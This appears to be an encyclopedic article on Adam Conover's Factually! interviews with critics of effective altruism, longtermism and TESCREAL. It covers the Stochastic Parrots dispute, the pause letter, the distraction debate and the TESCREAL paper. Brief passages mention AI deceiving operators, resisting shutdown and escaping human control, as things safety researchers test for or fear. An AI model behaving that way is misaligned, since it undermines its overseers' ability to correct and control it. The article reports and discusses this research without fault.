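# Adam Conover's interviews with critics of effective altruism, longtermism and TESCREAL

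## The podcast, its guests and the ideas they criticize

American comedian Adam Conover hosts *Factually!*, a weekly podcast on which he interviews researchers, journalists and activists about their work for an hour or more. Since 2021, several guests have criticized effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, or longtermism, the view that shaping the long-term future is a key moral priority. Others have criticized the belief that AI will soon far exceed human intelligence. Some critics argue that these ideas motivate both the people who warn that AI could destroy humanity and the companies building it.

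### Conover and *Factually!*

Conover made his name with *Adam Ruins Everything*, a truTV series that ran from 2015 to 2019. In it he corrected popular misconceptions while playing a version of himself that Nobody's Ever Asked Me That (2026), in *Adam Conover*, describes as a "nerdy, pedantic know-it-all". A companion podcast with longer expert interviews began in 2016. When the series ended, he turned that podcast into *Factually!*. In May 2019 the old feed, Adam Ruins Everything (2019), advertised the new show to its subscribers and named big tech as one of the subjects it would cover. He has since made *The G Word*, a 2022 Netflix series about government.

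Conover's own criticism of charity focuses on the very rich. In The A.V. Club's *Adam Conover on the myth of good billionaires*, an interview from after the November 2024 election, he recalled the video that built his YouTube audience, which he said brought the channel half a million subscribers within a week. Yvon Chouinard, the founder of the clothing company Patagonia, had given the company away, and the press praised him for it. Conover suspected the usual arrangement, in which a billionaire uses a charity to shield money from taxes while keeping control of it. He found one or two mildly critical articles and worked them into a script. He filmed some of the video in Bentonville, Arkansas, the home of Walmart, where the Walton family has paid for an art museum and miles of bike trails. Conover granted that this money had made the town a better place to live, but he objected that it came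 from a chain that, he said, had destroyed the downtowns of other American towns.

Effective altruists instead ask how much good a gift does compared with other uses of the same money. A donation could do very well on that test and still leave the donor with more power than Conover thinks anyone should have, so the two sides can easily argue without addressing each other's concerns. Conover is not hostile to measured giving as such. His Headgum podcast, *Factually! with Adam Conover*, includes a July 2020 interview titled "Why Giving Cash Works" with Michael Faye, co-founder of GiveDirectly. The charity gives money directly to poor people and has long had support from effective altruists. Faye and Conover discussed the evidence for cash and whether philanthropy can ever change a whole system.

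Conover told The A.V. Club that in an episode he recorded just after the 2024 election, he was mostly trying to be honest about his own reactions and to "be a mirror to the audience". He doesn't present himself as a cross-examiner. He also puts first-hand experience above research, saying that the sort of expertise held by a doctor who works with homeless people is "incontrovertible in a way that research is not". Effective altruists would usually put research first, because a practitioner can know that a programme helped the people in front of her without knowing whether the same money would have helped more people elsewhere.

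The AI interviews are good evidence of what a guest thinks, but rather weak evidence that the guest's view would survive a hostile questioner. The titles also call for some caution, since Conover told The A.V. Club that he felt a little pressure to make the podcast more "YouTube-friendly". He also has a declared position on AI. He is the skeptic in the episode of 31 December 2025, which Earwolf's *Factually! with Adam Conover* lists as "An AI Expert Challenges an AI Skeptic".

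### Effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good per unit of money or effort. Philosophy Talk's *Effective Altruism* (2022) attributes to its members the more demanding claim that everyone has a moral obligation to do the most good they can, even if this means setting aside the needs of the people closest to them. Many effective altruists claim only that whatever a person decides to give should go where it does the most good. An objection to the demanding claim, such as that it asks people to neglect their families, does not refute the more modest one. The movement has funded malaria prevention, farm animal welfare, and research on pandemics and AI.

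Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Its supporters usually start from the claim that people who will live centuries from now matter as much as people alive today. They add that these future people could be enormously numerous, and that actions taken now can affect whether they exist and how well they live. A critic can accept that future people matter equally and still deny that anyone today can predict, let alone steer, events so far away.

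Invented numbers show why the argument has such force for those who accept it. Suppose that ten trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives, and that some research project lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. Multiplying the two gives an expected benefit of ten million lives:

$$10^{13} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{7}$$

By that calculation, the project is better than a health programme that is certain to save ten thousand people. But nobody can measure the one-in-a-million figure, and if the true effect is a billion times smaller, the project's expected benefit is a hundredth of a life. Much of the philosophical argument over longtermism is about whether to act on such calculations at all.

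An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential, such as a worldwide dictatorship that never ended. Longtermists care about such risks because of the generations that would be lost, but a person can reject longtermism and still fear them, since a catastrophe in the next few decades would kill people who are alive now. So an argument against longtermism isn't automatically an argument against worrying about AI.

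The AI in question is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence means AI that far outdoes people at nearly everything. Critics often call those who expect an AI catastrophe "doomers" and those who promise AI abundance "boosters". The labels are unfriendly and blur some real differences. For example, a person may expect AI to cure diseases and also think it has a fair chance of escaping human control.

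### TESCREAL

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres proposed the acronym TESCREAL in 2023 for seven movements that, in their view, form one connected bundle. The letters stand for:

- Transhumanism: the project of using technology to take human bodies and minds beyond their present limits.
- Extropianism: an optimistic, largely libertarian branch of transhumanism that took shape around 1990 and prized endless growth and self-transformation.
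- Singularitarianism: the belief that machine intelligence will reach a point of runaway growth, the "singularity", and that people should work to make it go well.
- Cosmism: in its modern form, the hope that humans will merge with machines and spread intelligence through the universe.
- Rationalism: a community, centred on the website LessWrong, that studies how to reason better and took up the dangers of AI early. It has little to do with the seventeenth-century philosophy of the same name.
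- Effective altruism: the search for the most good per unit of money or effort.
- Longtermism: the priority of the long-term future.

The movements differ considerably in size and in what they ask of people. Extropianism was a small subculture of the 1990s, while effective altruism directs large sums of money. Some of the people grouped under TESCREAL reject the grouping.

Torres was once a transhumanist, longtermist and effective altruist and is now among the best-known opponents of all three movements. Gebru has been a guest on *Factually!*. The show's published episode lists contain no interview with Torres, though the lists have gaps. Torres is included here as co-author of the TESCREAL idea.

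### AI ethics and AI safety

Much of the disagreement in Conover's interviews is between two groups that both say AI is dangerous. AI ethics researchers and advocates focus on harms AI already causes, such as bias, labour exploitation and surveillance. AI safety researchers and advocates work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control.

Ethics researchers tend to start with people whom an existing system has harmed. When a face-recognition program matches the wrong man and the police arrest him, researchers can interview him and measure the program's error rate. Safety researchers are often thinking about a system that doesn't exist yet, and what it might do if its goals differed from those of its makers. Because nobody could study human extinction after the fact, they have to reason from theory and from the behaviour of weaker systems, which ethics researchers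 are apt to call speculation. Safety researchers usually reply that direct evidence would come too late to prevent the harm.

Their methods follow from this. In early work typical of AI ethics, Gebru and the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini ran commercial face-analysis software on photographs of people with different skin tones and found the highest error rates for darker-skinned women. Others in the field trace where training data comes from or interview the workers who label it. Safety researchers test whether a model will deceive its operators or resist shutdown, and they try to understand its internal workings. They also look for training methods that keep a model's behaviour in line with what people intend, a problem they call alignment.

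AI safety and AI ethics have different sources of funding, though they divide less clearly than either side sometimes suggests. The largest private funder of AI safety has been Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025 and mainly gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn is another major donor. Moskovitz and Tallinn were also early investors in the AI developer Anthropic, and such links are one reason critics see safety advocacy and the AI industry as a single world. AI ethics depends more on universities and general foundations such as Ford and MacArthur. But technology companies have also paid for ethics research, including at Google, where Gebru helped lead a team until December 2020. AI companies now employ their own safety teams.

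Conover interviewed people on the ethics side first. Headgum's catalogue lists Sarah T. Roberts in December 2019 on the people who moderate social media feeds behind the scenes, Safiya Noble in January 2020 on racism in search engines, and Ruha Benjamin in September 2020 on technology and race. In December 2020 Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee and organizer, discussed labour law and what the show called the "dangerous myths" around AI. Fears about future AI also came up by November 2022 at the latest, when the historian Yuval Noah Harari discussed his own.

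The two fields overlap. In December 2025 Earwolf billed Steven Adler, who had led product safety at OpenAI, as an "AI safety expert", yet the description of his episode begins with present harms, namely user suicides that led to wrongful-death lawsuits.

### The episodes

Nine interviews between July 2021 and March 2026 bear most directly on these ideas.

| Date | Guest | Episode | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
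| 28 July 2021 | Glen Weyl, technologist | "Is AI Really Inevitable?" | The belief that AI is bound to replace people |
| June 2022 | Emily Bender, linguist | "The Real Problem with A.I." | The term "artificial intelligence" and the promises of big tech |
| 26 April 2023 | Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru | "A.I. and Stochastic Parrots" | Common misunderstandings of AI |
| 6 December 2023 | Amy Schiller, author on philanthropy | "How the Wealthy Use 'Charity' to Screw Everyone Else" | Effective altruism and data-driven giving |
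| 2 October 2024 | Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists | "Two Computer Scientists Debunk A.I. Hype" | The marketing of AI |
| May 2025 | Karen Hao, journalist | Interview on her book *Empire of AI* | Quasi-religious belief in AI in Silicon Valley |
| 24 December 2025 | Steven Adler, former OpenAI safety lead | "An AI Safety Expert Explains the Dangers of AI" | The assumption that AI is safe |
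| 31 December 2025 | Ethan Mollick, business professor | "An AI Expert Challenges an AI Skeptic" | Conover's own skepticism |
| 18 March 2026 | Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor | "Debunking AI's 'Existential Risk'" | The idea of AI as a potential superintelligence |

The early episodes criticize the idea of AI itself. Factually!'s *Is AI Really Inevitable?* (2021) criticized pundits who claim that AI will soon replace humanity, and discussed whether people are choosing to make that happen. A year later, Earwolf's *The Real Problem with A.I. with Emily Bender* (2022) suggested that belief in the "fantasy of A.I." could be worse than the reality. The title of the next episode, Factually!'s *A.I. and Stochastic Parrots with Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru* (2023), comes from a paper Bender and Gebru wrote with colleagues. They use "stochastic parrot" to describe a language model as a system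 that strings words together by statistical pattern, without reference to meaning.

The Schiller interview explicitly targets effective altruism. The description of Factually!'s *How the Wealthy Use Charity to Screw Everyone Else with Amy Schiller* presents it as a movement that "seemed poised" to help donors who feel that their giving makes no difference, then raises the question of whether "treating people like data" helps. This criticism is about charity and does not mention AI. The publicity for Gebru's episode mentions neither longtermism nor TESCREAL, although she helped coin the acronym. Unless the recording shows that she made her case against those ideas on air, readers would need to look for it in her own publications.

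From 2024 the interviews turn to the AI industry and what its leaders believe. Factually!'s *Two Computer Scientists Debunk A.I. Hype with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor* covered products falsely labelled as AI, some of which are really the work of low-paid people. Conover also interviewed the journalist Ed Zitron in *The A.I. Bubble is Bursting with Ed Zitron*, which is about the cost and reliability of AI and so is not in the table. The interview with Hao was about faith in AI, and Headgum introduced it with the line that Silicon Valley "has started treating AI like a religion". No episode title mentioned existential risk until March 2026, when Narayanan and Kapoor returned to discuss their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that AI will spread, and that societies will govern it, much as they did earlier general-purpose technologies. Headgum presented this view as an alternative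 to the idea of a potential superintelligence.

Seven of the nine guests in the table came on as critics of AI hype, the AI industry or effective altruism. Adler came to warn about the technology, and Mollick came to argue with the host. The show billed none of the nine as a defender of effective altruism or longtermism, so defenders' replies have to come from outside the podcast.

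## 2021 to 2023: the charge that fear of future AI hides present harm

### Weyl and Bender on the term "AI"

Glen Weyl appeared on Factually! in July 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Weyl, an economist, founded the RadicalxChange Foundation, which promotes new designs for markets and democracy. He has also worked at Microsoft, as he mentions in Hear This Idea's *Glen Weyl on Pluralism, Radical Markets, and Social Technology*. Factually! advertised his view that AI "isn't really a technology". He and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier had called AI an ideology in a *Wired* article the year before.

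Weyl and Lanier argued there that "AI" is a loose label for many methods, most of which depend on data that ordinary people supply, usually without pay. People who use the label tend to credit the machine and forget those who supplied the data. The label also implies a goal, which is that a small technical elite should build machines to replace people rather than tools to help them. If that goal is a choice, society could choose differently. But a company can hold an ideology and still build what it wants, so Weyl's argument is little guide to what AI will be able to do.

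Conover first interviewed Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, in June 2022. Earlier that month, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine had said publicly that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. A week before the episode came out, Bender responded in *The Guardian* with an article arguing that human-like programs abuse people's empathy (listed in Bender, *Media*). Earwolf billed the interview as a discussion of whether the real problem is "how we're using the term in the first place". Bender still objects to the term "AI". According to Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026), she thinks companies use it to mean "venture capitalists, please give us money".

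### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper

Bender's objection to the term rests on a theory of language. In 2020 Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller explained it with a thought experiment. Two people on separate desert islands talk by telegraph through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which, although it has never seen anything on land. It then cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one islander. It manages small talk, but when a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus cannot help because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

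They argued that a language model trained only on text is in the octopus's position, because it has the form of language, meaning the words and their order, but no access to what speakers use the words to talk about. Bender also points out that children do not learn a language from television or radio alone and need to interact with people.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which Bender wrote with Timnit Gebru and others in late 2020 and presented in 2021, applied this theory to the large models that companies were then building. It argued that readers supply the meaning themselves because they are used to fluent text coming from a person.

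The paper's list of harms starts with the energy and money that training consumes. The authors also wrote that white supremacist and misogynistic views, among others, are "overrepresented in the training data". Rolling Stone India quotes that passage alongside an example of the result, in which a model given the words "the Black man worked as" continued with "a pimp for 15 years". The authors also objected that the datasets were too large for anyone to document properly. They warned that people can use fluent text without an author for disinformation, or trust it when it is wrong. They cited the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them".

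Most of these harms do not depend on the parrot theory being true. A model that understood every word would still use electricity, and it could still learn prejudice from its data.

Bender (2022), in *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, names seven people who worked on the paper, but only four appear as authors, including Margaret Mitchell as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". This was because of a dispute at Google, where Gebru and Mitchell led the Ethical AI team. Managers asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names. Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, said the authors had submitted it without waiting for internal review and had ignored relevant research on reducing bias and energy use. Gebru asked who had reviewed the paper and wrote that she would discuss a date for leaving if Google would not meet her conditions. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective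 immediately.

Gebru announced on 2 December 2020 that Google had fired her, and she has always maintained this. Tech Brew's *Inside a Hot-Button Research Paper* (2021) reported that search traffic for "large language models" went "from zero to 100" the following week. About 2,700 Google employees signed a letter of protest. Google dismissed Mitchell a few months later. In an interview with the Ford Foundation (2023), Gebru said that, as far as she knew, Google had hired her to warn people about harm from AI systems, and that she was doing exactly that when it fired her.

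The dispute is decent evidence that an AI company may act against employees who document present harms. Google's stated objections were about procedure and missing citations, so the dispute provides no evidence that fear of extinction helps companies take such action.

### The pause letter and the April 2023 interview

The two kinds of worry came into conflict in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. More than 31,000 people eventually signed it, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The letter's first footnote cites the Stochastic Parrots paper as evidence that AI with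 "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks.

Bender and her co-authors had argued nearly the reverse about the intelligence of such systems. The citation had some basis, though. In a passage that Willison (2023) quotes, they had warned that applications that believably mimic humans "bring risk of extreme harms". They meant harm to society and to particular social groups from deployed systems, while the letter's signatories were asking whether humanity should risk "loss of control of our civilization".

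Bender first responded that the letter fed the hype around AI while claiming to point out its dangers, Fortune (2023) reported. Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring active harms is "a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). On 31 March the four listed authors published a joint reply through DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded a year after leaving Google.

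They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as labeling synthetic media. But PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* quotes their view that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals. They wanted regulators to address the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. *Ethicists fire back at ‘AI Pause’ letter* quotes them calling longtermism a "dangerous ideology". They also objected to describing AI as an agent. Axbom (2023) quotes their view that accountability lies "not with the artifacts but with their builders".

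The letter did cover some present harms. Its signatories asked about propaganda and lost jobs, and called for independent audits and legal liability for harm from AI. They did not mention racial bias or the treatment of data workers, which were central to Gebru's work.

Conover's interview with Bender and Gebru came out on 26 April, less than four weeks after their joint reply. Factually! advertised a conversation about "what everyone gets wrong about A.I." but did not describe their arguments. In the reply, they had stood by the parrot theory of language models and dismissed both the "utopia" and the "apocalypse" predicted from AGI as fantasies. They had also said that the language used by people warning of catastrophe made the products sound more capable than they were.

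Bender made a similar case on her podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. The notes for the episode *A GPT-4 Fanfiction Novella* (2023) call the pause letter "criti-hype", a term for criticism that repeats a company's exaggerated claims while attacking them. The episode also mocked a Microsoft paper, cited in the pause letter, that had found "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. Gebru later made a wider case against the movements behind the letter in her work with Torres on TESCREAL.

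### The distraction argument

On 30 May, a month after the interview, more than 350 researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind (Goudarzi, 2023). Critics could now point to heads of AI companies who were warning about their own products.

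Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna attacked the statement that August in Scientific American. Their examples of real danger included wrongful arrests, discrimination in housing and management software that cheats workers of wages. The argument that they and other critics make has three steps:

1. The public has limited attention, legislators have limited time, and funders have limited money.
2. Talk of extinction uses these up, because it is more dramatic than a biased hiring tool.
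3. AI companies gain. While people argue about a machine that does not exist, nobody holds the companies responsible for the ones that do.

Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, applied the second step to government. AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause* quotes her as saying that the pause letter's focus "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need". By July, Conover's show was taking the third step in its publicity. The description of Factually!'s *The ACTUAL Danger of A.I. with Gary Marcus* (2023) criticizes some companies for wanting to regulate themselves on long-term risks while they "conveniently overlook" misinformation, bias and scams. Marcus, a cognitive scientist, had signed the pause letter, and he came on the show to discuss both short-term and long-term risks.

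The signatures of Altman and Hassabis fit the third step well. A company head loses little by endorsing a sentence that commits him to nothing, and saying that his product might end the world can make it sound powerful enough to be a good investment. The pause letter fits less well, since it asked the companies to stop their most valuable work and accept liability. Critics can answer that Musk had registered his own AI company earlier the same month and stood to gain if his rivals paused, but while that may explain his signature, it can hardly explain the thousands of others.

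Even if every step is right, the argument shows only that talk of extinction distracts from present harm, not that the risk of extinction is small. A *Nature* editorial had urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and *Big bang, low bar* answers that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Someone who thinks that AI has a five per cent chance of killing everyone would accept a good deal of distraction to reduce that chance. Bender and Gebru think the chance is far lower, and this is their real disagreement with the signatories.

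### Survey experiments on distraction

The second step implies that people who read about extinction should care less about present harms, which researchers can test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024. The researchers recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third.

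Depending on their group, participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's benefits, its immediate harms or its threat to humanity's existence. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone would not distort the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely these outcomes were and how much they would matter.

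The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall, and in the first experiment it rose slightly, by 0.18. Across all groups in the third experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

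One result does favour the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of hypotheses tested, the probability of seeing such a difference by chance was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. In the third experiment, which had more participants, there was a small difference in the opposite direction, well within what chance could produce.

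Some supporters of AI safety have read too much into the study. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, says the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes her as saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems. Five headlines are a weak imitation of years of news coverage. More importantly, a rating scale lets people rate every danger highly without choosing between them, while the distraction argument is about limited resources.

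Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, give a different reason to doubt the second step. They want more public pressure for AI governance and argue that campaigns about extinction have failed to produce it. They tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that those about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern more effectively. If they are right, extinction does not hold much of the public's attention.

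Neither study can show what happens among legislators or funders, who face much tighter limits. A committee that spends a day on rogue AI cannot spend that day on wrongful arrests. To find out whether the warnings draw attention away from present harms, researchers would have to compare hearings, bills and enforcement budgets before and after the spring of 2023, and estimate what would have happened without the warnings. The comparison is especially hard for funding, because donors who fund AI safety as effective altruists might otherwise have given to pandemic research or malaria nets, in which case AI ethics lost no money.

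At least some legislators accepted the critics' point, though the examples on both sides are isolated. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts that a committee of the British House of Lords warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. In Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), recorded after the November midterm elections, however, Bender and Hanna complained that leading Democrats were courting "AI safety" advocates although voters had turned against AI's boosters.

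### What AI's mathematical proofs refute

The critics of 2023 also relied on the judgement that language models only recombine text, which would make warnings about very powerful ones unrealistic. In 2020, Bender and Koller reported that an early model, GPT-2, could not complete "three plus five equals", and suggested that no model trained purely on text would manage it. In a lecture in November 2024, Bender said that when a language model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared the model to a Magic 8 Ball, according to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*.

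In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The result also settles two other central conjectures in analysis.

Chance cannot account for this. Suppose that a proof has a thousand steps and that a system has a 90 per cent chance of getting each one right, independently of the others. The chance that the whole proof is correct is then

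$$0.9^{1000} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{-46}$$

Even a system that made billions of attempts and let a checker throw out the failures would almost certainly never succeed.

The models also could not have found their results by repeating what people had written. The same month, Anthropic published an algorithm in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and one of its models had found the core of that algorithm without human input. The algorithm refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a basic problem in logic always takes exponential time to solve. Many results in computer science assumed the hypothesis was true, so a system that only repeated published papers would have repeated that assumption.

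Bender may have used "chance" more narrowly, to mean that no part of a model's training is designed to make its output true. That fairly described the models she wrote about in 2020, which learned only to predict the next word. Developers have since added training that rewards models for correct answers to problems in mathematics and programming.

The proofs do not settle whether the models understand anything. Bender defended her view on this question in a public debate with Sébastien Bubeck, who led the "sparks" paper. Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* describes the debate. Mathematics suits her side because Lean checks a proof by its form alone, without using the meaning of a term like "wave". Her opponents can reply that nobody finds such a proof without somehow representing the ideas in it, and that this is most of what people mean by understanding. The two sides would probably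 have to agree on a definition of understanding before any experiment could decide between them.

Greater ability also doesn't remove the harms described in the Stochastic Parrots paper. A model that can prove a theorem may still write something racist, and its owners may still underpay the people who label its data.

But fear of AI catastrophe never depended on machines understanding language in Bender's sense. An octopus that could design a working weapon would be dangerous even if it didn't know what a bear was. In their reply to the pause letter, Bender, Gebru and their co-authors dismissed the risks of "imagined" machines with "human-competitive intelligence". In mathematics, at least, such machines now exist. People can still argue that they will remain under control, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor did on Conover's show in 2026, but that argument has to be about control rather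 than capability.

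## 2023 to 2024: the case against effective altruism and the TESCREAL bundle

### Schiller on what charity is for

In December 2023 Conover devoted an episode to effective altruism itself. His guest, Amy Schiller, is an academic and journalist who worked in philanthropy for many years. She had just published *The Price of Humanity*, a book about how philanthropy went wrong and how to fix it. Factually! advertised the episode by asking whether effective altruism leaves out "what actually makes us human".

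On the recording, Schiller says that philanthropy went wrong when it became "a utilitarian practice and not an enabler of human flourishing". She had explained this more fully a month earlier to the sociologist Rachel Sherman (2023). The less contact donors have with the people they help, she said, the more they treat them as objects of pity, or as figures in a calculation of whether the investment will pay off. She blamed the "venture philanthropy" of recent decades, whose supporters wanted nonprofits to run like businesses, and saw effective altruism as its culmination. She called EA "global labor population management", meaning that it saves lives so that people can go on producing wealth.

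Schiller wants philanthropy to pay for things that make life worth living. Her examples include Andrew Carnegie's libraries, which he insisted should be beautiful, and the Statue of Liberty, which working people helped fund with very small donations. According to the NetGalley summary of her book, keeping people alive should be the job of public institutions.

Her remark about labour doesn't fit what effective altruists fund. Malaria mostly kills children under five, who will not produce any wealth for years, and campaigns for better treatment of farm animals are not meant to enlarge the workforce. Her claim that the movement favours what it can count is stronger. She complained to Sherman about an article in which the philosopher Peter Singer, whose work inspired effective altruism, asked how many lives the cathedral of Notre Dame was worth.

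GiveWell's estimates provide an answer to Singer's question. GiveWell, a nonprofit that looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar, estimates in *Our Top Charities* that a mosquito net costs about $6 to provide. It also estimates that the money it directed to the Against Malaria Foundation in 2022–2024 saved one life for every $5,500. Saving a life takes about 900 nets because most nets protect someone who would have survived anyway. After the cathedral burned in 2019, donors pledged roughly a billion dollars within days. At $5,500 per life, the same money would save about 180,000 people.

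The $5,500 is much less certain than the $6. GiveWell can take the cost of a net from a charity's accounts, but it has to estimate how many children would have died without one. Still, the estimate would have to be wrong by an enormous factor for the cathedral to save more lives. Schiller objects to making the comparison at all. Effective altruists reply that a donor who pays for the cathedral has chosen it over the nets whether or not she compares them.

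Sherman raised a similar problem, asking Schiller whether people would starve if a philanthropist moved money from food pantries to libraries and the pantries closed. Schiller answered that the change has to come in stages. First, people must demand more from government, and workers need what she calls a "giving wage", enough to live on securely and still give some away. Philanthropy can then turn to flourishing. This concedes a good deal, because a donor has little reason to stop buying nets until the first stage is complete. The governments of the countries where malaria kills the most children are among the least able to take over.

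But Schiller also wants donors to shift power. She suggested that the philanthropist MacKenzie Scott put a billion dollars into a strike fund for Amazon workers. Nobody can calculate a strike fund's cost per life saved, so a movement that relied only on such figures would never support one, even if it did more good than the nets.

Conover had given to charities that effective altruists favour. He says in the episode that he became critical of GiveWell because it recommended work on AI alignment and not on climate change. But the charities GiveWell recommends work on global health, and he seems to have been thinking of Open Philanthropy, a separate funder that grew out of GiveWell. Near the end he says, "I don't mind that my money went to bed nets," but adds that he could have done "a little better". A defender of effective altruism would have asked him what would have been better.

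### The collapse of FTX

Conover also says in the episode that effective altruism has been "largely discredited". The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed a year earlier, in November 2022, and a jury had convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud a month before the episode came out. He was the best-known example of "earning to give", or taking a highly paid job to donate the income. He chose this path after a conversation with the philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, and worked at the trading firm Jane Street before starting his own companies.

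Mounk writes in *The Problem with Effective Altruism* that the damage to the movement was so great partly because many of its intellectual leaders were close friends of Bankman-Fried and most of its core institutions had come to rely on his money. Critics had long argued that people who judge actions by their consequences will excuse wrongdoing in a good cause, and they could now cite Bankman-Fried as an example.

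In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay for the magazine *Asterisk*, Ozy Brennan replies that effective altruists universally condemned the fraud and that every large movement contains some people who do evil things. Brennan adds that 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers organization, has consistently advised against harmful jobs. This is a fair answer to the charge that the movement endorsed fraud, but it doesn't explain why people who pride themselves on weighing evidence trusted Bankman-Fried for so long. The scandal is good evidence about the leaders' judgement and the danger of depending on one donor, though it isn't evidence about whether bed nets prevent malaria.

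### Why Gebru and Torres wrote about TESCREAL

On the recording, Schiller also criticizes valuing humanity "only in terms of volume", by the number of beings who could ever be alive. This seems to be the closest that *Factually!* came to the case Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres made in "The TESCREAL bundle", which *First Monday* published in April 2024. The publicity for Gebru's own episode does not mention it, so this account of the case draws on Gebru and Torres's publications and on a 2023 Truthdig live event, *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*.

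Gebru started the collaboration in late 2022 to write about the influence of eugenics on the effort to build AGI. She said at the event that effective altruism had rubbed her "the wrong way" when she first heard of it, more than ten years earlier, because it made helping people abstract. Someone then told her that preventing a hostile superintelligence was the most important work in the world, even if the chance of one was tiny, because so many people could live in the future. She thought this was ridiculous, but at the time she could ignore the people who believed it. By 2023 they were funding and founding major AI companies, and she felt they were "preventing me from doing my job".

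Torres gave three reasons for leaving longtermism. The first was reading scholars who weren't white men, which made the longtermist vision of the future look impoverished. The second was studying population ethics, the branch of philosophy about how to value the creation of new people, and finding the arguments for longtermism weaker than expected. The third was the history of utopian movements that turned violent. Torres came to think that anyone who envisions a perfect future and believes the ends justify the means could excuse almost anything.

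They needed the acronym because their drafts had become unreadable. Each time they mentioned the philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, they had to explain that he was a transhumanist who had taken part in the Extropian movement, written about the singularity and helped to found longtermism.

### The argument of the paper

The first step is about the ties between people and institutions. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Torres describes more of these ties in *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the rationalist community, hired Ben Goertzel, the founder of modern cosmism, to work at his institute. Goertzel popularized the term "AGI", which he got from a former employee, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. Yudkowsky also co-founded the Singularity Summit with the investor Peter Thiel,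 and the conference helped DeepMind get its early funding from Thiel.

This history is useful and is the best-supported part of the paper. It shows how a handful of enthusiasts helped start a major AI company. It reveals less about the thousands of people who joined the industry later, and Jaiswal (2025) notes in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of the paper, that Gebru and Torres accept this. They argue that the ideologies drive the race to AGI even though some of the people in it do not hold them.

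Gebru and Torres also argue that the TESCREAL ideologies descend from eugenics, which they divide into two waves. The first began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century. Its eugenicists tried to change who had children, so that traits they approved of would become more common over generations. The second wave came with genetic engineering, which promised to improve people within a single generation. Transhumanism connects the two waves. Julian Huxley, who popularized the word in 1957, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. In the abstract, which appears on DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres conclude that much of the motive for AGI is "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition".

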